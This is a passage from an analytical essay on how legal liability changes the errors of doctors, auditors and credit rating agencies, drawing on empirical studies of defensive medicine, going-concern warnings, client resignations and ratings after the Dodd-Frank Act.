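Childbirth gave the opposite result. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) used the same military rules and again looked at hospital closures. They also compared births to the same mother in different settings, so that her lasting characteristics couldn't explain any difference. Immunity from lawsuits increased caesareans and the overall intensity of treatment, with no measurable harm to patients.

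This makes sense if liability pushes doctors away from whichever act is more likely to end in a lawsuit. For a patient with a headache, that act is usually sending her home without a scan, because the scan itself rarely injures anyone. With a caesarean, either choice can lead to a lawsuit, because the parents may sue if the obstetrician delays an operation the baby needed, and the mother may sue if an operation she didn't need injures her.

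The threshold rule can account for this, because a false rejection here is a needless caesarean, which can also get the doctor sued. Suppose that, lawsuits aside, the doctor considers a needless caesarean and a missed one equally bad and gives each a weight of 1. The doctor then operates when the chance that the baby needs a caesarean exceeds 50 per cent. If the threat of a suit adds 1 to the weight of a missed caesarean but 3 to the weight of a needless one, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 2), or 67 per cent, and the doctor operates less often.

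Studies of changes in state liability law have found no consistent effect on childbirth care. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that reforms reduced caesareans and other intensive procedures, ten that they increased them, and 30 of no effect. The findings may differ partly because studies mix different kinds of patients. Two studies found that caps on damages reduced caesareans in pregnancies that weren't high-risk, where the operation is more often optional. Another found that caps reduced caesareans among women who had received timely prenatal care and increased them among women who had received it late or not at all.

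Liability may also make surgeons less willing to operate. Chen, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment*, found that patients with a torn shoulder tendon or a break near the top of the upper arm were more likely to have surgery in states whose laws lowered liability risk. This is weaker evidence than the military studies because it compares different states instead of following each state through a change in its law. Patients' medical and social circumstances mattered more than the law.

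A cautious doctor may therefore do more or less, depending on the patient. A measure of total care can hide both responses, because an extra scan for one patient partly offsets a cancelled operation for another.

### Emergency doctors and gross negligence

Emergency doctors should be among the most responsive to a change in the law because they know little about their patients, have scanners close by and rarely see the same patient again. Texas made them very hard to sue in 2003 by requiring patients to prove gross negligence, and Georgia and South Carolina did the same in 2005. Lawyers in those states called the new standard "virtual immunity", according to MDedge.

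*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared these states with their neighbours before and after the change, using almost 3.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients at 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011. It examined CT and MRI scans, charges per visit and hospital admissions in each of the three states. Eight of the nine tests showed no reduction. The exception was Georgia, where charges per visit fell by 3.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 6.2).

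Georgia's result may be luck, since it was the only success in nine tests. If the law had no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, at least one result as strong as Georgia's would still turn up about 7 per cent of the time. But Georgia's confidence interval is more than five points wide, so a test of similar precision could easily miss a true reduction of 2 per cent.

Going by the dates Moghtaderi and colleagues give, all three states also capped non-economic damages in the same year they changed the standard for emergency care. Emergency doctors there gained both protections at once, which makes it more striking that they apparently went on ordering scans as before.

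Waxman says the reasons for ordering unnecessary tests are more complicated than fear of lawsuits alone, which is the reason doctors give (RAND, *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce 'Defensive Medicine'*, 2014). In an emergency department, scanning the patient may be the easiest course whatever the law is. Payment could matter too. Frakes (2015), in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, presents evidence that defensive medicine depends on how far doctors also profit from excessive care. Where fear of lawsuits and profit both encourage a scan, removing one may change little.

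Emergency doctors in Texas had also trained under the old law, and surveys suggest that doctors' fear of lawsuits follows the actual risk only loosely. Military doctors have worked under a stable rule since 1950, so their habits may have adapted to it more than civilian doctors' habits do in the six or eight years after a change in the law. This could be one reason why Frakes and Gruber found an effect and Waxman and colleagues mostly didn't.

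Some evidence does link emergency care to the risk of a suit. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* reports that hospitals in places with more malpractice claims admitted more emergency patients with low-risk chest pain between 2008 and 2017. But these places may also differ in other ways, and Waxman and colleagues' comparison accounts for such differences better.

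### Caps that led to more testing

The most surprising result is that some testing increased after states capped damages, when it should have fallen if fear of lawsuits drives testing. Moghtaderi and colleagues (2019) compared nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 with 20 states that had none, following a sample of about two million Medicare patients a year from 1999 to 2011. After the caps, the use of cardiac stress tests rose, and in most versions of the analysis so did the use of CT and MRI scans, typically by 4 to 6 per cent. Spending on laboratory tests and radiology rose by 4 to 5 per cent.

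Invasive heart procedures, such as catheter examinations, stenting and bypass surgery, didn't rise and probably fell. Moghtaderi and colleagues found no evidence that the caps affected death rates.

A companion study of patients with possible heart disease helps to explain the pattern. Doctors investigated about as many patients as before, but they more often began with a stress test and less often with a catheter. Patients were also much less likely to go from a stress test to a catheter, or from any of these tests to a stent or bypass. With less fear of lawsuits, doctors seem to have become more willing to accept the less certain result of a stress test. The number of stress tests rose because doctors had become less cautious, though counting only those tests would have suggested that they had become more cautious.

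Caps may also have made doctors more willing to take on difficult patients, who need more tests. Both explanations could be true, and spending figures alone can't separate them. Paik, Black and Hyman, in the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, also found that doctors provided more care to Medicare patients after the caps of the 2000s. Medicare sets its own prices, so the higher spending reflects more care rather than higher charges.

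More recent work hasn't settled whether caps affect testing. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a study by Ellenbogen and colleagues that found no evidence that the caps North Carolina and Tennessee adopted in 2011 affected diagnostic services. An older study found that caps reduced X-ray orders. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps have no clear effect on testing or childbirth but do reduce other kinds of care, generally without making patients worse off.

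Panthöfer (2022), one of the studies they describe, comes unusually close to measuring both errors. A needless antibiotic prescription resembles a false rejection, and a hospital admission for a condition that antibiotics can prevent may result from a missed defect. The study found that caps reduced prescriptions, with no change in these admissions. At least some of the prescriptions that doctors stopped writing were therefore probably unnecessary, although such admissions are rare enough that a small increase could go unnoticed.

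Courtemanche and Garuccio base their conclusions largely on counting which way the findings point. They acknowledge that a finding of "no effect" may mean that the law did nothing or that the study was too imprecise to tell. Most of the studies also predate the discovery of a problem with the usual difference-in-differences calculation. When states pass laws in different years, the calculation partly compares states that change their law later with states that have already changed theirs, which can bias the estimate if a law's effects build up slowly.

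### Errors that liability may prevent

Some of the precautions that liability encourages may cost very little, such as counting the sponges before closing a wound. If doctors and nurses became careless about these after a legal reform, spending would barely change, and deaths might not either. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, looked directly for such carelessness using Patient Safety Indicators, measures that a US government health agency developed to count harmful events in hospitals. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with other states.

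Preventable harm rose in the states with caps. A working version of the study, quoted by Relias Media, attributes the rise to a gradual relaxation of care. The rise included errors that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery, and errors that seldom do, such as infections from a tube in a large vein. Perhaps hospitals that feared lawsuits less put less effort into safety generally. Such a broad rise could also mean that something other than the caps was going wrong in those five states. The published study found the increase in certain non-fatal events and, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio, no effect on deaths after hospitalisation.

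Other evidence on caps and quality is mixed. Most of the results that Courtemanche and Garuccio collected show no effect, but they list one study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps, and another in which complications of childbirth rose. Mello and colleagues reviewed the research on liability and quality for the medical journal JAMA in 2020, and *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine* quotes their conclusion that a higher risk of liability was not significantly associated with better care.

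Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Kessler and McClellan looked at deaths and complications among heart patients, and a lapse in infection control might hardly affect either. Non-fatal safety events are more common than deaths in the hospitals that Frakes and Gruber studied, so an increase in them is easier to detect. Three of Zabinski and Black's five states introduced the gross-negligence standard for emergency care at about the same time as their caps, so the legal change in those states was bigger than a cap alone.

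Frakes and Gruber are harder to reconcile with Zabinski and Black. They also counted patient safety incidents and found no measurable increase, even though immunity is a much larger change than a cap. The results may differ because immunity in a military hospital applies to only some patients. A doctor can skip a scan for a soldier and order one for the soldier's wife, but a hospital can't easily run separate infection control systems for patients who can and can't sue. The families' right to sue may therefore protect the soldiers too. A cap applies to every patient, so it could weaken precautions that everyone shares.

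If that is right, the military studies measure the extra tests that liability adds for individual patients well, but not its effect on a hospital's general standard of care. Their finding of no harm would then be weak evidence of what would happen if nobody could sue. The increase in safety events after caps also looks more like people making less effort than a change in the rejection threshold, because a nurse who stops counting sponges isn't trading one kind of error for another.

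### Spending as a stand-in for false rejections

Treating doctors judge whether a patient needs treatment and also carry it out, so they are not pure reviewers. They can be sued over an operation that goes wrong as well as for failing to treat, and the two risks may partly cancel out. A contractor, by contrast, usually can't sue the engineer who refuses to certify his work. An auditor or building inspector whose legal risk comes almost entirely from missed defects might therefore respond more strongly than the 5 per cent that Frakes and Gruber found. But they might also respond less, because an insurer usually pays for a doctor's extra test, while an auditor who issues an unwelcome warning may lose the client.

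Spending is also only a rough measure of false rejections. The extra tests given to patients who could sue include useful scans as well as false alarms. Billing records can't separate the two because they usually don't show whether the patient had the disease the doctor was testing for.

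## Audit records: going-concern warnings and dropped clients

Useful warnings are easier to tell from false alarms in audit records than in hospital bills. Researchers can match auditors' reports on thousands of struggling companies with what happened to each company over the following year, and count how many survived after a warning and how many failed without one.

*An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms* (Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch, 2018) gives typical error rates from a review of earlier research. About 40 to 50 per cent of companies that go bankrupt had received no going-concern warning, and about 15 per cent of surviving companies had received one. *There's No Place Like Home* (Blay, Moon and Paterson, 2016) cites a much higher rate of false warnings, 90 per cent, but this is the share of warnings that go to companies that don't file for bankruptcy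 within a year, whereas the 15 per cent is the share of survivors that get a warning.

The two measures differ widely in data from Taiwan. Chang (2026), in *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners' Audit Quality?*, studied the yearly audit reports of financially distressed companies from 1999 to 2023. Auditors had warned in 101 of the 233 cases where the company went bankrupt the next year, missing 57 per cent. They had also warned in 780 of the 27,888 cases where the company survived the next year, or just under 3 per cent. Those 780 still make up 89 per cent of all the warnings, because far more companies survived than failed.

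### Why a false warning may not be a mistake

A company that survives after a warning may still have been in danger of failing. Some survive only by selling themselves cheaply to a competitor or persuading a bank to write off part of a loan. Hardies and colleagues prefer to call false warnings and missed failures "misclassifications" rather than errors, because neither necessarily means the audit was poor.

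A warning can also change what happens to the company. It may push managers to sell assets, or a parent company to put in money, and so prevent the failure. Researchers would then count the warning as a false rejection. Or it may frighten off lenders and cause a bankruptcy, and researchers would count it as correct. Hardies and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of such bankruptcies among private Belgian companies, which have fewer sources of money than listed ones. Results from other countries conflict. An auditor who believes that warnings cause bankruptcies may also withhold one to protect the client.

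The true error rates are therefore uncertain. Comparisons between periods or places are more reliable, because most of these distortions should affect both sides about equally.

### What each error costs a large or small firm

In the auditor's version of the threshold rule, let L be the cost of a needless warning, λ the chance of a suit after a missed failure, and W the wealth the audit firm would then have at risk. According to *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, the auditor should warn whenever the probability of failure exceeds

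L / (λW + L).

Suppose a needless warning costs any audit firm $1 million in lost business. A small firm with $5 million at risk and a 10 per cent chance of being sued should warn only if failure is more than 67 per cent likely. If the chance of a suit rises to 40 per cent, that threshold drops to 33 per cent. A large firm with $20 million at risk may already face an 80 per cent chance of a suit, because plaintiffs prefer to sue firms that can pay. Its threshold is then about 6 per cent, and raising the chance of a suit to 90 per cent lowers it only to about 5 per cent.

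In this example, tougher law changes the small firm's behaviour much more than the large firm's. But if neither firm had faced any real risk of a suit before, the same increase in risk would have affected the large firm more, because it has more to lose. Using the model to predict which firms will react more therefore requires evidence on how likely each was to be sued before the law changed.

### When American auditors became harder to sue

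In 1995 the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which generally limited the damages an auditor owed to its share of the blame. Before then, an auditor that was only slightly at fault could have to pay for the entire loss if the client had no money left. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, say the Act significantly reduced audit firms' exposure to lawsuits over their listed clients.

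Geiger and Raghunandan examined the audit reports of 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. They found that auditors were less likely to have warned about a failing company after the Act than before it, after controlling for company size, financial stress, debt default and how long the auditor took to report. Missed defects therefore became more common when legal risk fell, as the threshold rule predicts.

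The Act also turned the auditor's professional duty to assess whether a company could survive into a legal one, as the two researchers explained in the Journal of Accountancy (2001). That should have encouraged more warnings, which makes the drop more striking. But the late 1990s were boom years, when a weak company might reasonably have looked safer. And because every company in the study went bankrupt, the study can't show how many needless warnings the Act prevented. If auditors dropped nine needless warnings for each useful one they dropped, the public may not have lost much.

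Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) report in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, argued in 2000 that auditors had faced a weaker threat of litigation since 1994 and that this could influence their behaviour.

Two years later, after the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased auditors' responsibilities. Chang reviews studies that found a sharp fall in missed failures after the Act, followed by a gradual return to the earlier level. Because the improvement faded while the law was still in force, auditors were probably also reacting to the scandal, which had destroyed the audit firm Arthur Andersen.

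Evidence from other countries is mixed. When audit firms switch from unlimited to limited liability, their partners have less of their own money at risk. Chang cites a Chinese study in which auditors whose firms made this switch became less likely to put any kind of reservation in their reports. Similar studies in Britain and Japan found no significant effect.

### Judges who favour investors

American auditors face different legal risks in different parts of the country. Investors bring most securities suits in federal court, and appeals go to one of 12 regional courts, called circuits, where three randomly chosen judges hear each case. Earlier research found that in circuits with more liberal judges, companies were more likely to be sued, courts dismissed fewer suits, and settlements were larger.

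*Federal Judge Ideology* uses this variation to study going-concern opinions. It scores each circuit by the probability that a random three-judge panel has at least two judges appointed by Democratic presidents. A circuit with 12 judges scores 24 per cent if four are Democratic appointees and 76 per cent if eight are. The study compares 17,073 yearly audit reports on listed companies that were losing money or using up cash between 2001 and 2014. It counts only first-time warnings, because an auditor who repeats last year's warning has an easier decision.

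Smaller audit firms gave more warnings in liberal circuits than in conservative ones, while the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) gave about as many in both. A typical difference between circuits (one standard deviation) raised a smaller firm's chance of issuing a warning by 0.88 percentage points, from a base of about 10 per cent. The smaller firms' false rejection rate rose significantly, but their rate of missed failures didn't fall significantly. Neither error rate changed significantly for the Big Four.

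The researchers tested whether other differences between companies in liberal circuits and companies elsewhere could explain the result. The result held after they allowed for the local economy, state politics, state liability law and the distance to the nearest SEC office, and when they compared the same company at different times. Judges' politics also did not predict which companies went bankrupt.

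The study would have struggled to detect a benefit from liability, so its result is weaker evidence than it first appears that liability only adds false warnings. For every 1,000 reports by small firms, a typical difference between circuits adds about nine warnings. If one warned company in ten goes bankrupt within a year, the figure that Blay and colleagues cite, those nine warnings would catch roughly one more failure. Bankruptcies are rare and unpredictable, so the study could easily miss an improvement that small. Under the threshold rule, an auditor who treated a missed failure as nine times as bad as a false alarm would also issue roughly this mix of useful and needless warnings.

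Some of the extra warnings may also come from imitation. Blay and colleagues examined 22,862 audit reports on distressed companies from 2001 to 2011. They found that smaller audit firms were up to 6 per cent more likely to issue a first-time warning if auditors in their state had issued many warnings the year before. The false rejection rate rose and missed failures didn't fall, as in circuits with liberal judges.

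In interviews, auditors at smaller firms said they paid particular attention to warnings issued nearby. These auditors often belong to state accounting societies and attend training with local competitors, while the Big Four run their own training for staff from across the country. Perhaps hearing about other companies' troubles makes failure seem more likely than it is. A high rate of warnings might also reflect a real legal threat that the researchers couldn't measure. Local influence can make auditors less accurate without any change in the law, but imitation could also spread one firm's fear of being sued to its neighbours.

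### Tougher sanctions in Sweden

Private lawsuits are a minor threat to Swedish auditors, who worry more about the government board that disciplines them. The board imposed only one sanction connected with going-concern reporting between 2004 and 2008, but 37 between 2009 and 2013, all but two of them more serious than a reprimand. Every sanction was for failing to warn rather than for warning needlessly, which makes the penalty closely resemble liability, although it threatened the auditor's licence instead of money.

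Researchers compared 7,143 private Swedish companies that went bankrupt with 7,143 that survived. They matched each pair on industry and year, and roughly on size and the risk of bankruptcy indicated by their accounts. Auditors had given going-concern warnings to 9.5 per cent of the failing companies in 2004 and 36 per cent in 2013. After allowing for other differences, the chance of a warning from 2009 onwards was about 8 percentage points higher than before for companies that failed, and 1.6 points higher for companies that survived.

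The rate of missed failures fell about five times as much as the rate of false warnings rose. But the researchers matched one survivor to each failure. If there were more than about five equally weak survivors for each company that failed, the added false warnings would outnumber the added correct ones. That seems likely, since most weak companies survive any given year.

Some evidence also suggests that Swedish auditors became more accurate as well as more cautious. A statistical model can be tested by how often it rates a randomly chosen failing company as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen survivor. Adding the auditor's warning to the model raised this rate from 72.2 to 72.9 per cent before 2009, and from 77.9 to 79.0 per cent from 2009 onwards. The gain was only slightly larger in the later period, but if auditors had just issued extra warnings at random, the warnings should have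 become less informative.

The weak point of the analysis is that it did not allow for a steady upward trend in warnings. Sweden introduced its going-concern standard only in 2004, and the share of failing companies that received a warning had already risen to nearly 15 per cent by 2006, long before the sanctions. Auditors may simply have been getting used to the new standard. The financial crisis probably made them more pessimistic too, but the analysis did allow for the crisis.

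A new standard can make auditors more cautious even without new penalties. According to Hardies and colleagues, stricter going-concern rules in 2000 led Belgian auditors to miss fewer failures and give more false warnings.

### Taiwanese partners after a lawsuit

In Taiwan, the individual partners who sign an audit report are legally responsible for it, and one investor-protection centre brings nearly all shareholder group lawsuits. Chang could therefore follow named partners before and after a suit. If being sued made them more cautious, they should have missed fewer failures but given more false warnings. If they learned to judge companies better, at least one type of error should have fallen without the other rising.

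| Clients of | Survivors that received a warning | Failing companies that received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Partners who were never sued | 2.4% | 41.3% |
| Partners before a suit | 3.5% | 41.0% |
| Partners after a suit | 3.1% | 58.6% |

False rejections didn't change significantly after a suit, while missed failures fell. Chang concludes that the partners had learned from the experience rather than just become more cautious.

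The evidence for learning is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only 29 of the cases in the last column came after a suit. Partners warned about 17 of those companies, and at their earlier rate they would have warned about 12, so the improvement amounts to five companies. The difference remained significant after Chang adjusted for 15 characteristics of the auditor and the client, and for year and industry, but that is a lot to adjust for with 233 failing companies. The result for entire audit firms is based on more cases and is in the same direction. After a firm's first suit, its partners missed fewer failures and didn't give significantly more false warnings.

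Leaving out partners who quit auditing after a suit didn't change Chang's results. That check matters because lawsuits may remove weaker auditors, which could make the remaining group look better even if nobody had learned anything. The study excludes suits by individual investors, so it probably covers the more serious cases, which may teach a partner more than a minor claim would.

After a court ruled in their favour, partners gave false warnings to 2.1 per cent of surviving clients, down from 3.5 per cent before the suit. An unresolved lawsuit may keep auditors cautious partly because they don't know what the court will demand, which fits Calfee and Craswell's theory of uncertain legal standards.

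### Why the audit studies disagree

| Change in pressure on auditors | False warnings | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| US reform of 1995 (legal risk fell) | Not measured | Rose |
| More liberal US judges, smaller firms | Rose | No clear change |
| More liberal US judges, Big Four | No clear change | No clear change |
| Swedish sanctions from 2009 | Rose | Fell |
| Lawsuit against a Taiwanese partner | No clear change | Fell |

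The studies disagree partly because few companies fail. The Taiwanese data include about 120 surviving companies for every failing one. With so few failures, researchers can detect a small rise in false warnings but only a large fall in missed failures. The Swedish researchers avoided this problem by collecting thousands of bankruptcies, and they found a clear fall. Missed failures among small American firms may therefore have fallen modestly, despite the finding of "no clear change."

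The kind of pressure probably matters too. Swedish inspectors and Taiwanese courts examined a particular auditor's work, so the auditor could find out what had gone wrong and do better. From the politics of a regional appeals court, an auditor can learn only that missing a failure has become more expensive. An easy response to such a general threat is to lower the threshold for issuing a warning. This explanation fits the theory and the laboratory work on accountability, but it rests on a handful of studies from countries that differ in many other ways.

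Large firms also reacted differently in America and Sweden. In America, liberal judges affected only the smaller firms, while in Sweden most tests found that the Big Four responded more than the smallest firms. The model of error costs allows for both results. American investors were already likely to sue a Big Four firm over a failure, so judges friendlier to investors changed little. In Sweden, almost nobody had been sanctioned before 2009 for failing to warn, and a large firm had more reputation to lose than a small one.

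### Does a warning protect the auditor?

An auditor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to warn only if the warning makes a suit less likely or less expensive. Comparing companies that did and didn't receive a warning can give the wrong answer about whether it does, because auditors tend to warn about the companies most likely to end up in court.

Warnings can appear to attract lawsuits even if they prevent them, because auditors warn about the riskiest clients. Suppose that, without a warning, investors in risky clients have a 20 per cent chance of suing the auditor and investors in other clients have a 4 per cent chance. If a warning halves that chance and auditors warn only about the risky clients, they will still be sued over 10 per cent of the risky clients, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

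Kaplan and Williams (2013) dealt with this two-way causation by estimating both relationships together for listed American companies. They found that auditors at higher risk of being sued were more likely to issue warnings. Blay and colleagues cite the study as evidence that warnings protect auditors from lawsuits, and Chang cites it as evidence that warnings reduce the amount auditors pay.

To separate the two effects, a study needs something that affects whether the auditor warns but doesn't otherwise affect whether investors sue. This is hard to find, because most of what makes an auditor doubt a company, such as heavy debts or a falling share price, also makes investors more likely to sue. The finding is still plausible, and mock jurors also blamed auditors less when the auditors had disclosed more.

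Even partial protection can influence the auditor. If a missed failure would cost four times as much as a needless warning, and a warning removes that whole cost, the auditor should warn once failure is more than 20 per cent likely. If a warning removes only half of the cost, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. If it removes none, the auditor has no selfish reason to warn.

Hardies and colleagues note that clients are more likely to change auditors after receiving a going-concern warning, so an auditor who issues one can lose business. But Blay and colleagues point out that a company about to fail is unlikely to pay fees for many more years. The wish to keep the client should therefore influence auditors most when the company might well survive, which is also when a warning is most likely to prove unnecessary.

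### What cautious auditing does to clients

Hardies and colleagues cite research showing that companies with a going-concern warning are less likely to get a bank loan and get worse terms if they do. This is the main harm from a false rejection, and it is probably worst for small private companies that can't raise money by selling shares.

Stricter liability may still help companies in general to borrow. Chy, De Franco and Su studied American states that changed how far outsiders could hold auditors liable. According to Chang, they found that clients of auditors who faced greater liability were more likely to get bank loans, and their loans were larger on average. Banks apparently trusted the accounts more. This benefit goes mostly to companies that never receive a warning, so researchers who count only right and wrong warnings will miss it.

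An auditor's caution can also affect how managers run a company. In *Real Effects of Auditor Conservatism* (2021), Chy and Hope link it to lower spending on research and development. A manager who can't persuade a strict auditor to accept flattering accounts can still reach a profit target by cutting a research project, because research costs are normally deducted from that year's profit. The accounts may then be accurate while the company is worse off. Liability could therefore make lending easier and research less attractive, and a table of missed failures and false warnings would show neither effect.

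### Turning the client away

An auditor can also avoid the risk by refusing to work for the company. This makes the auditor's record look better, because a firm that drops its shakiest clients will miss fewer failures and give fewer false warnings even if its judgments are no more accurate.

There is good evidence that legal risk plays a part in auditors' resignations. Krishnan and Krishnan (1997) found that litigation risk was higher among clients whose auditors resigned than among clients who dismissed their auditors. Shu (2000) also linked resignations to an increase in the client's legal risk, but found a second cause, a poor fit between the client and the audit firm's usual business. For example, a large firm may drop a client that has become too small to be worth the trouble. Counting every resignation as a response to liability would therefore exaggerate the effect of liability.

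Pressure from regulators can also lead auditors to drop clients. Daugherty and colleagues (2011) found that some American audit firms gave up their listed clients and deregistered from the PCAOB, the audit regulator, after it gave them a critical inspection. If those firms had been doing poor work, investors may be better off, provided the clients could find a better auditor.

Legal pressure can make a large audit firm more cautious and still leave investors with more missed failures, if the clients it drops move to a less cautious firm. Suppose a large firm audits ten companies, each with a 40 per cent chance of failing, and warns about any company whose chance of failing is above 6 per cent. All ten get a warning. The firm then decides that the companies are too risky and resigns. A small firm with less to lose takes them on, but warns only when the chance of failing is above 50 per cent.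 None of the ten now gets a warning, and about four of them fail without one.

Weak companies seem to be less common among large audit firms' clients. In Sweden, the Big Four audited about 36 per cent of companies between 2005 and 2013 but only about 32 per cent of the bankrupt companies in the matched study. The Big Four may have turned away weak companies, or weak companies may have moved to cheaper auditors.

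*Federal Judge Ideology* offers a more direct test. If legal risk drove large firms away from risky clients, companies in liberal circuits should have been more likely to have a smaller auditor. The study found no significant difference, but audit fees were higher in those circuits for clients of both large and small firms. Auditors apparently charged for the extra risk. The study could have missed some refusals, though, because it can't identify companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another, or that failed to find an auditor and left the stock market.

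### When more liability leads to more refusals

In theory, an auditor's decision to accept a client also depends on whether the fee can cover the risk. Laux and Newman (2010) modelled this decision in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* and found that auditors turn away the most clients when liability is either very weak or very strict, and the fewest when it is in between.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Investors will pay more for shares in a company whose accounts they trust, so an audit makes the company more valuable. They also benefit from the right to claim damages, so the company can pass some of the expected damages on to them through a higher share price. They don't benefit from lawyers' bills or the auditor's lost time. Leaving the damages aside, the audit goes ahead only if it adds more value than it costs in work and legal expenses.

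| Liability | Value the audit adds | Cost of the audit work | Legal expenses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $300,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | Refuse |
| Moderate | $900,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | Accept |
| Strict | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | Refuse |

Under weak liability, investors know that the auditor has little reason to look hard, so the audit adds too little value to be worth doing. Moderate liability encourages a more careful audit, which the company can afford. Strict liability makes the audit only slightly more valuable but more than doubles the legal expenses.

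A rise in liability can therefore increase or reduce refusals, depending on how strict the law already was. The effect can also depend on whether the law raises damages or the cost of disputing them. The fees auditors charged in liberal circuits suggest that most American companies could still pay for the extra risk, though there may have been a few young or volatile companies that couldn't, which the average would not show.

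### Is a refusal just good screening?

Defenders of strict liability can reply that auditors ought to turn some clients away. A company whose managers lie to the auditor may hide a fraud however hard the auditor looks, and no fee can make up for that. A listed American company has to announce its auditor's resignation, which may alert investors before any fraud comes to light. Dropping such a client is a correct rejection, and liability works as intended when it encourages this.

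This is a fair reply about dishonest clients, but legal risk is a poor measure of dishonesty. A company's shares may be volatile because it is developing a new drug, and a big fall in the share price gives investors both a reason to sue and large losses to claim. Such a company can be honest and still pose a greater legal risk to its auditor than a small, stable company whose managers are stealing from it. An auditor who screens clients by the likely cost of a lawsuit will therefore turn away some honest companies.

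Auditors may resign because they have found out something about a client or mainly to protect themselves. Both explanations predict more resignations among companies with high litigation risk, so evidence of that pattern can't show which is right. A better test would compare companies that auditors dropped with equally risky companies that they kept. If the dropped companies later turned out to have false accounts more often, the auditors had found out something about them, whereas they were mainly protecting themselves if the two groups turned out to be equally honest.

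The public learns less from even a justified refusal than from a going-concern opinion. In the opinion, the auditor states its doubts, and the company's lenders can decide how seriously to take them. A resignation could mean that the managers are dishonest, that the fee was too low or that the firm's lawyers were nervous. An audit firm that declines a new client usually doesn't have to tell investors anything, and the next auditor may know no more than the investors do.

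## Changes in the law: credit rating agencies and building authorities

The whole job of credit rating agencies and building authorities is to review. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and building authorities decide whether construction plans and finished work comply with the building code. In 2010 the US Congress made rating agencies easier to sue. New Zealand's government has been trying since 2025 to reduce what building authorities, most of them local councils, can owe when a building turns out to be defective. Researchers have checked thousands of American ratings for both kinds of error, but the evidence that liability made New Zealand's councils too cautious is mainly testimony.

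### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Ratings run from AAA, the highest, to D, for a bond already in default. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade, and those rated BB+ or lower are speculative grade. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency has a reason to be lenient, much as an auditor does. Structured finance products are securities built from mortgages and other loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many of these products, and large numbers of them then defaulted.

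Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) explains that agencies had previously defended themselves by arguing that a rating is an opinion and therefore free speech. An investor had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate, and few suits reached trial. Under the Act, an investor who sues for fraud needs to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the bond properly, which is easier but still harder than proving ordinary negligence. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies, and allowed it to suspend an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if the agency's ratings prove inaccurate.

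Almost all of these threats concern missed defects. An agency can expect a challenge from investors or the SEC if a company defaults soon after receiving an investment-grade rating, but neither is likely to challenge a low rating for a company that stays solvent.

### More false warnings, but no missed defaults to prevent

Dimitrov and colleagues examined 26,625 rating announcements on American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. They counted a speculative rating as a false warning if the bond didn't default within a year, and an investment-grade rating as a missed defect if it did.

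False warnings fell from 44.8 per cent of all ratings before the Act to 39.2 per cent afterwards, because companies were recovering from the recession and their ratings improved. But with each company's finances and bond market conditions held constant, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the Act, a rise in probability of about 14 percentage points for a typical bond.

The definition of a false warning is crude, because a speculative rating means that default is more likely than usual, not that it will happen within a year. Very few of these bonds default that soon, so a "false warning" is nearly the same as a speculative rating. Yet when Dimitrov and colleagues analysed rating levels directly, the odds of a speculative rating had risen by a factor of only 1.19. The gap between this and the rise in false warnings probably comes from differences between the two statistical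 models, which suggests that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Dimitrov and colleagues still found a rise in false warnings when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only ratings of B+ or lower as warnings.

The study found no missed defects before or after the Act, so it could have shown harm from extra caution but not a reduction in missed defects. It also covered the part of the market where ratings had worked best. Dimitrov and colleagues left out structured finance because so much else had changed in that market. They also left out financial companies such as Lehman Brothers, which still had investment-grade ratings when it collapsed in 2008. We can't tell from these data whether the Act prevented bad ratings in those areas.

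The study also measured how much investors learned from a rating change. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02 per cent around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65 per cent after it. The average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 per cent, although that difference is less certain. Reactions to upgrades didn't change significantly. If agencies downgrade companies partly to protect themselves, investors have good reason to take less notice of downgrades, as the government does with reports in Takáts's model of banks that report too many transactions.

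### Liability or reputation?

A rating agency that misses a default may have to pay damages and may also lose customers who no longer trust its ratings. Dimitrov and colleagues compared industries to test how much reputation mattered. In industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three big agencies, has a low market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's face less competition and have more future profit to lose. The new legal rules applied in every industry, so if agencies feared only damages, their ratings should have changed by similar amounts everywhere.

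In the quarter of the market where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, compared with 1.35-fold elsewhere. Downgrades also lost much of their effect on bond prices there, but not in other industries. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the agencies were protecting their reputations.

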